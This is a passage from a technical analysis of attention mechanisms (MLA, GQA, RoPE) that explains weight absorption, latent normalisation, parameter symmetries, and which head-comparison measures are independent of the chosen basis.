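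This small example of the two ways of computing leaves out scaling and the rotary part. Suppose the latent has two coordinates and a head has width one. The head's query at some position is 3, its key up-projection is (2, 1) and its value up-projection is (1, −1). The absorbed query is then 3 × (2, 1) = (6, 3).

| | Latent | Key | Query times key | Absorbed query times latent | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
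| Position 1 | (1, 2) | 4 | 12 | 12 | −1 |
| Position 2 | (2, 0) | 4 | 12 | 12 | 2 |

The scores are equal, so the head gives each position a weight of one half. Averaging the values gives 0.5. Averaging the latents gives (1.5, 1), which the value up-projection also maps to 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The two positions have the same key for this head even though their latents differ. For another head with key up-projection (0, 1), the keys would be 2 and 0.

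After absorption, the layer runs like MQA, with one key and one value per token shared by all 128 heads. It differs from the MQA layers that Shazeer trained in three ways. The shared vector is four times as wide as a head. It serves as both key and value, whereas MQA has a separate map for each. And each head can use only part of it, because the head's absorbed queries always lie in the 128-dimensional subspace that (W_UK^h)^T can produce, and its absorbed output map has rank at most 128. A true MQA layer with heads of width 512 would have neither restriction.

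Absorption reduces memory traffic but requires more arithmetic, since a dot product of 512 numbers takes four times as many multiplications as one of 128. Geens and Verhelst also compare storing the combined matrix (W_UQ^h)^T W_UK^h with rebuilding it from its factors at every step. The stored matrix has 1,536 × 512 = 786,432 entries per head, three times as many as the two factors together, so rebuilding it can be faster on chips with spare arithmetic capacity. They point out that both variants implement the same algorithm with identical weights. An analyst can likewise choose whichever grouping of the matrices suits the question.

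### The full circuits and their ranks

Multiplying all the maps together gives each head's circuits from residual stream to residual stream:

W_QK^h = W_DQ^T (W_UQ^h)^T W_UK^h W_DKV

W_OV^h = W_O^h W_UV^h W_DKV

Both are 7,168 × 7,168 matrices of rank at most 128, because the narrowest point is still the head width. Looked at one at a time, MLA heads are no more limited than MHA heads of the same width. The limits appear only at the level of the layer. Two groups are the closest that GQA with these heads comes to the same cache size:

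| One attention layer at the widths of DeepSeek-V3 | MHA | GQA, 2 groups | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers cached per token | 32,768 | 512 | 576 |
| Value maps | 128 | 2 | 128 |
| Directions that the queries can read, at most | 7,168 | 7,168 | 1,536 |
| Directions that the keys can read, at most | 7,168 | 256 | 512, plus 64 for the rotary key |
| Directions that the values can read, at most | 7,168 | 256 | 512 |
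| Directions that the heads can write to, at most | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |

In MLA, the content keys and the values read the same 512 directions. In GQA, the key maps and value maps are unrelated, so a layer can match tokens on one set of features and move a very different set. An MLA layer has to fit both sets into one latent. Any latent feature that one head uses to match tokens is therefore also available to every head's value map, though a particular head's up-projection may discard it. Finding a feature in the latent is thus not enough to tell whether the layer uses it for matching, moving, or both.

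The rank of 128 is an upper limit, and some heads have a much lower effective rank. In *Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention*, McCormick computed the singular values of the combined value and output maps in V3, which are the OV circuits apart from normalisation. He defined effective rank as the number of singular vectors needed to keep 99.9% of the squared size of a matrix. In layer 13, about 16 of the 128 heads had such a low effective rank that he estimated they needed only half of their 128 dimensions. The output maps in that layer had consistently high rank, so the low rank came from the value maps. In layer 25, both maps were close to full rank for all heads.

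This is consistent with the full column rank that Feng and Li found, because they counted every singular value that was not numerically zero, whereas McCormick discards small ones. A threshold on squared size also does not measure how much a direction affects the model's behaviour. A weak direction can still matter if the latents vary strongly along it, and McCormick says that only evaluating the model on real tasks would show how much one can cut.

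### What the normalisation of the latent changes

The equations so far leave out a step that DeepSeek mentions only among the model's settings. After each down-projection, V3 applies RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies every coordinate by a trained gain. According to *Anatomy of an LLM*, the code applies it to the 512 numbers of the KV latent after splitting off the rotary key and before the up-projections. The latent that the heads receive is therefore

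c_j = Γ W_DKV x_j / ρ_j

where Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains and ρ_j is the root-mean-square size of W_DKV x_j. (A tiny constant in the formula prevents division by zero.) The gains are the same for every token, so they can go into the up-projections: W_UK^h Γ replaces W_UK^h, and W_UV^h Γ replaces W_UV^h. The gains of the query latent go into W_UQ^h in the same way.

DeepSeek also mentions extra scaling factors at these narrow points. For the queries, *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) gives the factor as the square root of the ratio of the two widths, which for V3 would be √(7,168/1,536), or about 2.16. The code in *Anatomy of an LLM* contains no separate factor. A constant factor can be folded into the weights, as the gains can, but anyone computing absolute scores has to check the model's code rather than rely on the published equations.

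What remains is one number per token. With the gains folded in, the content part of the score and the contribution of position j to the head's output are

x_i^T W_QK^h x_j / (ρ_i^Q ρ_j √192)

a_ij^h W_OV^h x_j / ρ_j

Here ρ_i^Q is the corresponding size for the query latent. If one records ρ_i^Q and ρ_j while the model runs, these formulas are exact for that run. Elhage and colleagues treat layer normalisation in much the same way, and the approximation has similar drawbacks.

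An analyst working from weights alone does not know ρ_j and may rank positions wrongly. Suppose two tokens have content scores of 6 and 5 before the division, and their latents have sizes 2 and 1. The true scores are then 3 and 5, which reverses the order. The query's size matters less because it divides all the scores for position i by the same number, which can only make the pattern sharper or flatter. All heads share ρ_j, so it cancels when the analyst compares two heads' content scores for the same pair of positions.

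Splitting x_j into the contributions of earlier layers can cause another error. The contributions add up if ρ_j is held fixed, but removing one from the running model changes ρ_j and rescales the rest of the latent. If the removed part is orthogonal to the rest and makes up a tenth of the latent's squared length before the gains are applied, the rest grows by about 5%. If it makes up half, the rest grows by 41%. An analyst can check the size of this effect on recorded latents before treating ρ_j as fixed.

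The normalisation also couples otherwise independent heads. For example, a latent might consist of two orthogonal parts of equal size, one used only by head 5 and the other only by head 6. If an earlier layer doubles the part for head 5, the whole latent grows, so normalisation shrinks the part for head 6 to 63% of its previous size. Head 6 then moves a weaker value although nothing has changed in the directions it reads. In GQA, the only counterparts to this effect come from the normalisation before the whole layer and the optional normalisation of queries and keys.

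Even so, W_DKV maps at least 6,656 of the 7,168 directions in its input to zero. Adding any of them to x_j leaves the latent exactly unchanged, and ρ_j too, since the model computes ρ_j from the latent. The addition therefore cannot affect any head's value or content score for that token.

### Whether the heads share values

Two heads in an MLA layer generally have different values for the same token, so they are not siblings in the sense used for GQA, but they compute those values from the same 512-dimensional latent. Each head's value up-projection reads a subspace of at most 128 dimensions of this latent. Since 4 × 128 = 512, at most four heads can have mutually orthogonal 128-dimensional read subspaces. V3 has 128 heads, so some of their read subspaces must overlap.

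How much overlap is forced depends on only three numbers. A convenient measure for two heads is to take a random vector of length one from the first head's read subspace, project it onto the second head's, and ask what share of its squared length remains on average. The result is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. For H heads of width d_h in a space of n dimensions, the average over all pairs of heads cannot be smaller than

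(H d_h / n − 1) / (H − 1)

To derive this, let P_h be the projection onto the read subspace of head h. The sum of all the P_h has trace H d_h, and a symmetric n × n matrix with that trace has a squared Frobenius norm of at least (H d_h)²/n. Each head's product with itself contributes d_h to this norm, and the rest comes from overlaps between different heads. Dividing the rest by the number of pairs and by d_h gives the formula.

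| Space that 128 heads of width 128 read from | Dimensions | Heads that can be mutually orthogonal | Lower bound on average overlap | Average overlap of random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV latent in V3 | 512 | 4 | 24.4% | 25.0% |
| Query latent in V3 | 1,536 | 12 | 7.6% | 8.3% |
| Whole residual stream, as in MHA | 7,168 | 56 | 1.0% | 1.8% |

An average overlap of 25% between the value maps of an MLA layer would not be evidence that the heads have learned to do similar things, because random maps would overlap just as much. The same figure would be remarkable in an MHA layer of this size. Having fewer heads makes little difference, since Kimi-K2, which McCormick describes as the same architecture with 64 heads, still has a lower bound of 23.8%.

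The average also doesn't show how the overlap is distributed among pairs of heads. In one extreme arrangement, the 128 heads fall into four sets of 32. All heads in a set read the same 128 dimensions of the latent, and different sets read orthogonal ones. Each head then overlaps completely with 31 of the other 127 and not at all with the rest, so the average is 24.4%, exactly the lower bound. For values, such a layer would be GQA with four groups. A layer in which every pair of heads overlapped by about a quarter would have nearly the same average but no groups, so one has to look at individual pairs to tell the two apart.

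GQA fixes this distribution in advance. Sibling heads overlap completely, while the architecture doesn't force heads from different groups to overlap as long as the residual stream is wide enough to hold all their read subspaces. In MLA, training determines the overlap, which can take any form that fits into the latent.

Unlike sibling heads in GQA, two MLA heads with identical attention patterns do not generally merge into one head of width 128, because the rank of their joint absorbed output map, W_O^1 W_UV^1 + W_O^2 W_UV^2, can reach 256. The rank of such a sum cannot exceed 512, however many heads it includes, so if all 128 heads of a layer had the same pattern, four heads of width 128 could replace them.

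Feng and Li found a regularity in the products of sibling circuits. It has no general counterpart for heads that share a latent either, because these heads need not have the same value map.

McCormick asks whether reading from a single 512-dimensional subspace might make the functions of a layer's heads more uniform. The dimensions alone do not answer this, since heads with overlapping value maps are as free to attend and write differently as heads in the same GQA group. He also suggests that when the space is small, two heads that need the same feature may be more likely to learn it in the same form, and that both would then improve the same part of W_DKV during training. Testing either idea requires trained models and a fair comparison with MHA.

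### Grouped-query attention as a special case

Leaving out RoPE and the normalisation, any GQA layer can be written as a latent layer that caches the same amount. One stacks all the key and value maps of the layer into a single down-projection, so that the latent at position j is the list of all its keys followed by all its values:

c_j = [W_K^1 x_j; …; W_K^G x_j; W_V^1 x_j; …; W_V^G x_j]

This latent has 2G d_h numbers, as many as GQA stores. The key up-projection of head h selects its group's block, so it is zero except for an identity matrix at block g(h). The value up-projection is zero except for an identity matrix at block G + g(h).

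With two groups and the head widths of V3, the latent would again have 512 coordinates. Heads 0 to 63 would take their keys from the first block of 128 coordinates and their values from the third. Heads 64 to 127 would take their keys from the second block and their values from the fourth. No value map would read the first 256 coordinates. A trained MLA layer has no such blocks, and each up-projection can mix all 512 coordinates differently.

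This construction is central to the claim in *TransMLA* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) that MLA can express more than GQA with the same cache. The latent layer can compute everything a GQA layer can, and it can also do things GQA cannot, such as give all 128 heads different values.

Serret and colleagues, however, call the two designs completely equivalent when there are no rotary embeddings. Multiplying out the maps turns any MLA layer into MHA, with W_UK^h W_DKV as the key map of head h and W_UV^h W_DKV as its value map. The scores and outputs do not change, but in V3 the cache would grow from 512 numbers to 32,768. Both claims are correct, because the equivalence holds if the number of KV heads may rise to the number of query heads, while Meng and colleagues hold the cache fixed.

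Turning an MLA layer into GQA with fewer than H groups requires more. All the heads in a proposed group must read the same subspace of the latent with their key maps, and likewise with their value maps. In symbols, there must be one 128 × 512 matrix B^g for the group such that every member's key up-projection has the form

W_UK^h = A^h B^g

with a 128 × 128 matrix A^h of its own. The matrix A^h can then move into the head's query map, which leaves B^g W_DKV as the common key map. For the values, the head's own matrix moves into its output map. An analyst can test this for two heads by stacking their key up-projections, with the gains folded in, into a 256 × 512 matrix. If the heads could share a KV head, its rank is 128 at most; if not, it can be as high as 256. The singular values after the 128th show how close the pair comes. The same test has to succeed for the value up-projections.

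With RoPE, neither GQA nor MLA can be rewritten exactly as the other, because GQA rotates the whole key and MLA rotates only a separate part of it. TransMLA therefore converts existing models approximately. Serret and colleagues describe the method in three steps. It rotates the keys of different KV heads into one another so that a few heads hold most of the positional information, drops RoPE from the other heads, and then compresses the joined key and value matrices to a lower rank. Meng and colleagues used it to cut the cache of LLaMA-2-7B by 93%, but needed to train the model on 6 billion more tokens to restore comparable performance.

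As with the conversion from MHA to GQA, findings about the original model's heads may not carry over. Two of the three steps discard something, and the further training can change each up-projection separately, so heads that started with the same values may end up with different ones. The initial choice of matrices may matter too. The first version of *TransMLA* (2025) reports that a model initialised with identity matrices scored 82.11% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 81.96% for the GQA model. It attributes the larger gain of its main variant to an orthogonal decomposition of the weights, but says the reasons were still under study. If this attribution is right, two factorisations that initially compute the same function can lead to different models after training.

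### What each form of the computation exposes

The expanded form, which computes every head's keys and values, has the same attention patterns as the absorbed form and writes the same vectors to the residual stream, apart from small rounding differences. However, the two forms produce different intermediate vectors, and an analyst can record or change only those that the software computes.

| Content part, for one head in DeepSeek-V3 | Expanded form | Absorbed form |
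|---|---|---|
| Query | 128 numbers | 512 numbers |
| Key at position j | 128 numbers, specific to the head | The latent, 512 numbers, common to all heads |
| Value at position j | 128 numbers, specific to the head | The latent again |
| Average over positions | 128 numbers | 512 numbers |

A model may switch between the forms partway through a text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) calls them the MHA mode and the MQA mode of MLA. It states that V3.1-Terminus uses the MHA mode for training and processing the prompt, and the MQA mode for generating new tokens. Code that records the "keys" of such a model could collect vectors for the prompt that differ in width and meaning from those for the answer.

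The absorbed form makes it easier to compare the queries of different heads. Absorbed queries from all 128 heads lie in the same 512-dimensional space as the latents, so any of them can be dotted with any latent. The ordinary 128-dimensional queries of two heads lie in different spaces, so their dot product is not meaningful.

When using the absorbed form to study what a head moves, an analyst can mistake information the head discards for information it writes. The head's average of the latents has 512 dimensions, but its value up-projection keeps at most 128 of them. If a classifier trained on this average recovers the grammatical number of a noun, that information may lie entirely in the 384 or more dimensions that the head discards. Training the classifier on the 128 numbers after the value up-projection, or on the head's output, avoids this mistake.

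If memory allows storing only one set of vectors, the latents are the better choice, because an analyst can later compute every head's values and content keys from the latents and the weights. The latent can't be recovered from a single head's key and value, which together determine at most 256 of its 512 dimensions.

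## Choosing quantities that can be compared between heads

Different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. Comparing heads by a quantity that differs between such sets can mislead, because the quantity can change when the function does not. Several familiar measures have this problem, including the norm of a key map and the size of a gradient. Sharing keys and values leaves fewer ways to change the weights without changing the function, but some remain.

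### Rewriting a group without changing the model

Suppose one KV head serves two query heads. At some position, the first head's query is (2, 1) and the second head's is (0, 3). An earlier position has the key (4, 1), so the two scores before scaling are 9 and 3. Now multiply the key map by 10 and divide both query maps by 10. The key becomes (40, 10), the queries become (0.2, 0.1) and (0, 0.3), and the scores are still 9 and 3. The key map's norm is now ten times larger, but the model's outputs are the same.

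If we divide only the first head's query map, its score stays at 9 but the second head's score rises to 30. This makes the second head's attention pattern much sharper and changes the model. In MHA, the second head would have its own key map, so the head would be unaffected.

The factor 10 can be replaced by any invertible d_h × d_h matrix S, and a second matrix T does the same for values and outputs:

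W_K^g → S W_K^g, W_Q^h → S^(−T) W_Q^h

W_V^g → T W_V^g, W_O^h → W_O^h T^(−1)

S^(−T) is the inverse transpose of S, and the changes to W_Q^h and W_O^h apply to every head h in group g. The matrices cancel in all the group's QK and OV circuits.

Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, proved that GQA has no other ways to rewrite the weights near a given set of weights. Each group has one S and one T, whereas in MHA each head has its own. The theorem requires that all query, key, value and output maps have full rank and that no two heads in the layer have the same QK circuit. The second condition is necessary because two siblings with the same QK circuit act as one head, so adding any matrix to one output map and subtracting it from the other would be another way to rewrite the weights.

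Because the theorem is local, it does not cover renumbering the heads. Sibling heads can swap numbers if their query and output maps move together, and whole groups can swap too. The theorem also assumes attention without RoPE, bias terms or normalisation of queries and keys. If a model normalises its keys, multiplying W_K by any positive number leaves attention unchanged even if the queries are not adjusted, so the norm of W_K means even less.

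### How much freedom RoPE leaves

RoPE inserts a rotation that depends on the distance between tokens between the query map and the key map, so S cancels only if it commutes with all these rotations. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows for MHA that such an S can only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately. This takes two numbers per pair, which reduces the number of free parameters in S from d_h² to d_h. *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) describes the same reduction.

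We derive here that the result extends to GQA. Repeating the shared matrices for each query head turns the layer into an MHA layer, in which each head could have its own S. But sibling heads must keep identical key maps, so if the key map has full rank, they must all use the same S.

For a layer with 32 query heads of width 128, the numbers of free parameters are:

| | Query-key side | Value-output side |
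|---|---|---|
| MHA | 32 × 128² = 524,288 | 524,288 |
| GQA, 8 groups | 8 × 128² = 131,072 | 131,072 |
| MHA with RoPE | 32 × 128 = 4,096 | 524,288 |
| GQA with RoPE, 8 groups | 8 × 128 = 1,024 | 131,072 |

RoPE rotates each pair of key coordinates at its own speed, which distinguishes the pairs from one another. It is therefore meaningful to say that a head matches tokens mainly through slowly rotating pairs, but not to single out one coordinate within a pair. RoPE does not rotate values, so their coordinates are not distinguished in this way, and "coordinate 5 of the value" refers to nothing in the function the model computes.

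*Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) uses this freedom to make real models easier to store at low precision. It learns one rotation per KV head and merges it into the value map and into the output maps of all siblings. On a short text, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 9.56 at full precision, with or without the rotations. With weights rounded to four bits, perplexity was 27.69 without the rotations and 16.76 with them, though the method also rotates activations in the MLP layers. Two copies of a model that behave identically at full precision may therefore have quite different value vectors.

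Training does not pick a basis at random, but the regularities it leaves can themselves mislead. Nguyen and Montúfar show that under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the following difference stays constant for each group:

Σ_h ‖W_Q^h‖² − ‖W_K^g‖²

where h runs over the siblings. If the weights grow well beyond their initial size, the key map's squared norm approaches the sum of its siblings' squared norms. With four siblings of similar size, the key map ends up about twice as large as each query map. An analyst might take this for a sign that keys matter more than queries, when it only reflects how many heads share the key map. Real training follows the rule loosely: in a language model trained with ordinary gradient steps, Nguyen and Montúfar found that some of the conserved quantities drifted during long runs.

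### The extra freedom of a latent

MLA has this freedom for each head, because every head has its own key and value up-projections. The latent adds another kind. Leaving out the normalisation for a moment, we can choose any invertible 512 × 512 matrix N for a layer of DeepSeek-V3 and set

W_DKV → N W_DKV, W_UK^h → W_UK^h N^(−1), W_UV^h → W_UV^h N^(−1)

for all 128 heads. Every key and value stays the same, and only the latent changes. This adds 262,144 free parameters per layer.

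The small example used earlier for absorption had latents (1, 2) and (2, 0), a key up-projection (2, 1) and a value up-projection (1, −1). We can describe the same latents by the sum and the difference of their coordinates:

| | Original coordinates | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Latent at position 1 | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Latent at position 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Key up-projection | (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) |
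| Value up-projection | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Keys | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Values | −1 and 2 | −1 and 2 |

The head's value depends on both of the latent's numbers in the original coordinates but only on the second in the new ones, and the two descriptions are equally correct.

RMSNorm restricts the choice of N. With the gains folded in as before, the heads receive z_j divided by its size, where z_j = W_DKV x_j. After the change they would receive N z_j divided by its size. If N stretched some tokens' latents more than others, the divisor would change by different factors for different tokens, and no fixed change to the up-projections could make up for that. N must therefore be a rotation or reflection times a constant, so that it stretches all latents equally, and the normalisation removes the constant. This derivation assumes that the latents vary in all 512 directions and that the heads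 together read all of them. Rotations of a 512-dimensional space still have 130,816 free parameters.

Individual latent coordinates therefore have no built-in meaning, with or without the normalisation. Training might still align some of them with recognisable features, for instance because common optimisers treat each weight separately. To show this, an analyst would have to find those coordinates easier to interpret than the coordinates of a randomly rotated latent.

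Deleting single coordinates is equally arbitrary. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) removes one of the coordinates between the factors of a product BA, where both matrices have full rank. Depending on which equivalent pair of factors one starts from, the product can change by any amount from its smallest nonzero singular value upwards. This applies directly to an MLA latent without normalisation, and to the value of a KV head in GQA, where B is the stacked output maps of the sibling heads. If equivalent pairs can differ only by a rotation, the change is bounded but still depends on the basis.

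The restriction to rotations is useful because rotations preserve angles. In a normalised latent with the gains folded into the weights, we can use cosines to compare two tokens' latents or the absorbed queries of any two heads. The overlap between heads' read subspaces in the latent is also well defined. Cached latents usually include the gains, so we divide these out before computing cosines between latents.

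### Measures that do and do not depend on the basis

S and T cancel in W_QK^h and W_OV^h, so anything computed from these products can be compared between heads, including their norms, singular values and singular vectors. These quantities can be computed without building the full d × d matrices. For example, the squared Frobenius norm of a QK circuit is the trace of (W_Q^h W_Q^(hT)) (W_K^g W_K^(gT)), which requires only two d_h × d_h matrices.

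Subspaces can also be compared between heads. When T recombines the rows of a value map, the singular vectors of W_V^g change but the map's read subspace does not. Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions orthogonal to the first pair, and so on. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of the matrix of dot products between an orthonormal basis of one subspace and an orthonormal basis of the other. Using orthonormal bases removes the effect of T. The average overlap used above for MLA heads is the mean of the squared cosines.

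| Question | Depends on the basis | Does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly can a head tell positions apart? | Norm of W_K^g or W_Q^h | Singular values of W_QK^h |
| Which directions does a head pass on most strongly? | Singular vectors of W_V^g | Singular vectors of W_OV^h |
| Do two heads read similar directions? | Cosine between their value maps | Principal angles between their read subspaces |
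| How much does position j contribute? | Attention weight times the length of v_j | Length of a_ij^h W_O^h v_j |
| Does a head treat two tokens alike? | Cosine between their values | Cosine between W_O^h v_j and W_O^h v_k |
| How much does a head matter? | Norm of the gradient for a weight matrix | Change in the output when the head is removed |

The product of a gradient and a change in value can be safely compared between heads. If a value changes from v to v + Δv between two inputs and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to v, then g^T Δv estimates the effect on the loss. In the new basis, Δv becomes T Δv and g becomes T^(−T) g, so the product stays the same. Attribution methods that approximate patching use this product.

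"Safe" here refers only to rewriting the weights within an attention layer. One should also fold the gains of the normalisation before the layer into the maps, or they will distort subspaces and norms. In models with RMSNorm, one can rotate the whole residual stream if all layers change to match. This preserves the angles between heads of one model but makes comparing entries of W_OV between two models meaningless. A basis-independent measure can still be a poor one. The norm of W_QK^h is an example, because it includes directions that the residual stream hardly ever uses.

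### Direct comparisons between siblings

Siblings' queries are scored against the same keys, and any S changes them in the same way, so we can add, subtract and scale them. If one head's query is always twice its sibling's, that head ranks all positions in the same order but attends more sharply, and this is true in every basis. The difference between two siblings' queries is itself a query, whose score with each key is the difference between the two heads' scores. If we give one sibling's query to the other, the second head will attend exactly as the first does.

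None of this works for two MHA heads. Each has its own S, so we can rotate the first head's queries and keys by 90 degrees without changing the second's. If a query from each head pointed in the same direction before the rotation, the two may now be orthogonal, even though the model's outputs stay the same.

Sibling heads share values, so one can apply both of their output maps to the same recorded value and compare the results. The same comparison would not be meaningful between MHA heads, because each head's output map is suited only to that head's own values.

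However, a common basis does not make lengths and angles meaningful. Suppose values have two coordinates and two siblings write only to one direction of the residual stream, with output maps (1, 1) and (1, −1). The cosine between these maps is 0. If we multiply the second coordinate of every value by 10 and divide the matching entries of both output maps by 10, the heads' outputs stay the same, but the maps become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and their cosine rises to 0.98. Comparing W_O^12 with W_O^13 by their cosine would have this flaw for the two pronoun heads of Qwen3-1.7B, but comparing their OV circuits, or their outputs for recorded values, would not.

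### How rescaling changes gradient rankings

Researchers often rank heads by the size of their gradients, for instance to decide which ones to remove. When we multiply a key map by 10, its gradient becomes ten times smaller, and the gradients of its siblings' query maps become ten times larger. Kim tested how much this matters in practice by rescaling the heads of a trained model by different factors, checking that its outputs had not changed, and ranking the heads again.

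The main tests covered 66 combinations of a layer with either its query-key or its value-output maps, in text classifiers built on models such as BERT. In the median test, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients stayed in the top three after rescaling. Kim also used such rankings to choose 22 heads to remove from a sentiment classifier based on ELECTRA. The lists from the two versions differed in four heads. After pruning, one model had an accuracy of 94.84% and the other had 50.92%, which is close to guessing.

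The only GQA model in the study was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers, each with 32 query heads and 4 KV heads. Kim gave all siblings in a group the same factor, as GQA requires, and ran 44 tests.

| Median over tests | Text classifiers | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap, ranking by gradient norm | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Mean gradient norm after rescaling, relative to before | 2.98 | 3.39 |
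| Top-3 overlap, ranking by effect of removing each head | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rescaling never changed TinyLlama's predicted tokens. But when Kim selected the three heads with the smallest gradients in a layer before and after rescaling, the two selections had no head in common in the median test. Removing one set instead of the other changed perplexity by up to 1.53. The intact model's perplexity was 18.77.

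Kim also proved that rescaling can produce any ranking of heads, provided each head can be rescaled independently and has nonzero gradients. In GQA, groups can be rescaled independently, but query heads in the same group must be rescaled by a common factor. This changes their query gradients in the same proportion and so preserves their order. Rankings by query gradients are therefore less arbitrary within a group than between groups, although a more general change of basis can still reorder heads within a group.

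These results do not imply that published gradient rankings are badly wrong. The main tests on text classifiers used factors from 0.125 to 10, whereas Kim found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would be enough to balance the norms of paired maps in eight public text and image models. Milder rescaling did less damage on average. With factors between 0.5 and 2, the mean top-3 overlap in one classifier was 0.79. Single cases could still be affected a great deal. In a paraphrase-detection model, factors in the same range led to pruned versions whose accuracy differed by 17.89 percentage points. Kim tested no MLA model, and it is unknown how unbalanced the groups of large GQA models are.

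One remedy is to balance the norms of paired maps before computing gradients. This gave identical rankings in all of Kim's attention tests, but it corrects only for scale, not for a general S or T. Kim therefore also derived a score for a whole product, such as an OV circuit, that stays the same under any change of basis. Kim notes that removing heads can still harm accuracy even when two versions of a model agree on which heads to remove.

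The same procedure tests whether any other measure depends on the basis. For a GQA model with RoPE, one draws a random invertible T for each group, changes the value map and all the siblings' output maps to match, and rotates and rescales the pairs of query and key coordinates. If the model's outputs stay the same but the measure changes, the measure depends on the basis.

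## Splitting an attention score into content, position and features

A head's QK circuit does not depend on the choice of basis, but with RoPE it does depend on the distance between the query and key tokens. To explain why a head attends to a token, an analyst therefore has to separate the effect of the tokens' content from the effect of their positions.

### One QK matrix for each offset

Write D = j − i for the offset from the position a head attends from to the position it attends to. D is zero or negative, since heads only look backwards. In a GQA layer with RoPE, head h has the QK matrix

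W_QK^h(D) = (W_Q^h)^T R_D W_K^g(h)

At the last token of a 1,000-token text, the head uses 1,000 different matrices, one for each offset. R_D is invertible, so the subspace the head reads on the query side is the same at every offset, and so is the subspace it reads on the key side. The offset changes only which direction at position i matches which direction at position j.

A head with just two coordinates shows how much the pairing can change. Suppose RoPE turns them by 45 degrees per token and the query is (1, 0). Without the division by √d_h, two possible keys score as follows:

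| Tokens back | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key A = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Key B = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The same query and key A score +1 at offset 0 and −1 when the key is four tokens back, a rotation of half a turn. Key B scores 0 at offset 0 and gets the highest possible score when it is two tokens back.

For a pair of coordinates with rotation speed θ, query (q_1, q_2) and key (k_1, k_2), the contribution to the score is

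(q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2) cos(Dθ) + (q_2 k_1 − q_1 k_2) sin(Dθ)

which *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) gives with the opposite sign convention for distance. A head of width 128 has 64 such pairs, so 64 cosine matrices and 64 sine matrices, each of rank at most two, generate its whole family. At offset 0 every sine is zero. The familiar product W_Q^T W_K therefore keeps only the cosine matrices, and *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) locates the directional part of the head's behaviour in the sine terms that it loses.

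Other position schemes make the score easier to split. With ALiBi, the score is an ordinary dot product minus a penalty that grows with distance, so the QK matrix is fixed and position enters as a separate term. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) contrasts this with RoPE, where all positional information is inside the product of query and key. *RoVE* (2026) proposes rotating the values too, which would give each head a family of OV circuits as well.

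### Summarising the family

The simplest option is to fix the offset between the two tokens. This gives exact scores for tokens that far apart but doesn't show what the head does at other distances. It suits a head whose working distance is known, such as a previous-token head at D = −1. Multiplying out the weights without RoPE is equivalent to fixing the offset at zero, where a token attends to itself. *SVD-Attention* (2026) decomposes the resulting matrix for the heads of Llama-2-7B, an MHA model, but treats it only as a proxy and keeps the rotation when running the simplified model. It notes that an extension to GQA would have to account for the shared key map.

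Averaging over offsets hides the contribution of pairs that rotate fast, so a head that relies on them would look inactive. In the table above, both keys average to zero, although the head distinguishes them sharply at most distances. With the usual settings, the fastest pair in a real head turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. Over 1,000 tokens, the fastest pair nearly averages out, while the slowest keeps more than 99% of its cosine part.

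The contributions of the pairs add up to the attention score, so the score can be split exactly by rotation speed. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, did this for Gemma 7B. They measured the average length of the part of each query and key that rotates at each speed, and found that the model mostly uses the slow pairs. The fast pairs matter in a few heads that attend by position alone, such as always to the previous token. Results for Llama 3.1 8B, which uses GQA, were consistent with this.

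As Barbero and colleagues acknowledge, these lengths only limit how much a pair can contribute to the score, because two long pieces at right angles contribute nothing. Key lengths also depend on the basis, while the product of the query and key lengths does not.

An analyst cannot assume that the match at offset 0 fades with distance, because Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, some key scores highest at exactly that distance. For random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at all distances, so it does not decay.

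In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) keep one matrix per head by applying the rotation to the residual vectors instead. They multiply each residual vector by a matrix that depends on its position, and W_Q^T W_K then gives the correct score. This requires query and key maps of full rank, which they checked in three models. In GQA, the key-side multiplier depends only on the shared key map, so heads that share keys can also share the multiplier. The drawback is that the same feature appears as different vectors at positions 5 and 50.

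A single name may not fully describe a head whose role changes with position. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) points out that a RoPE head could in principle attend to duplicate tokens at even positions and act as an induction head at odd ones. A claim about a head's role is therefore more useful if it gives the distances at which the analyst observed that role.

### Why latent attention has a separate rotary key

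Absorption in MLA merges the key up-projection into the query, so that one vector per head can be compared with every latent. If RoPE acted on the ordinary keys, the rotation would stand between the two maps:

(q_i^h)^T R_D W_UK^h c_j = ((W_UK^h)^T R_D^T q_i^h)^T c_j

The absorbed query on the right now depends on D. In the two-coordinate example, with an identity matrix as the up-projection, it would be (1, 0) for a latent at the same position and (−1, 0) for one four tokens back. With 1,000 earlier tokens, each head would need 1,000 absorbed queries. The alternatives are to rebuild all the keys at every step, which gives up the saving in arithmetic, or to store them, which gives up the saving in memory. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) identifies this problem as the reason for DeepSeek's design.

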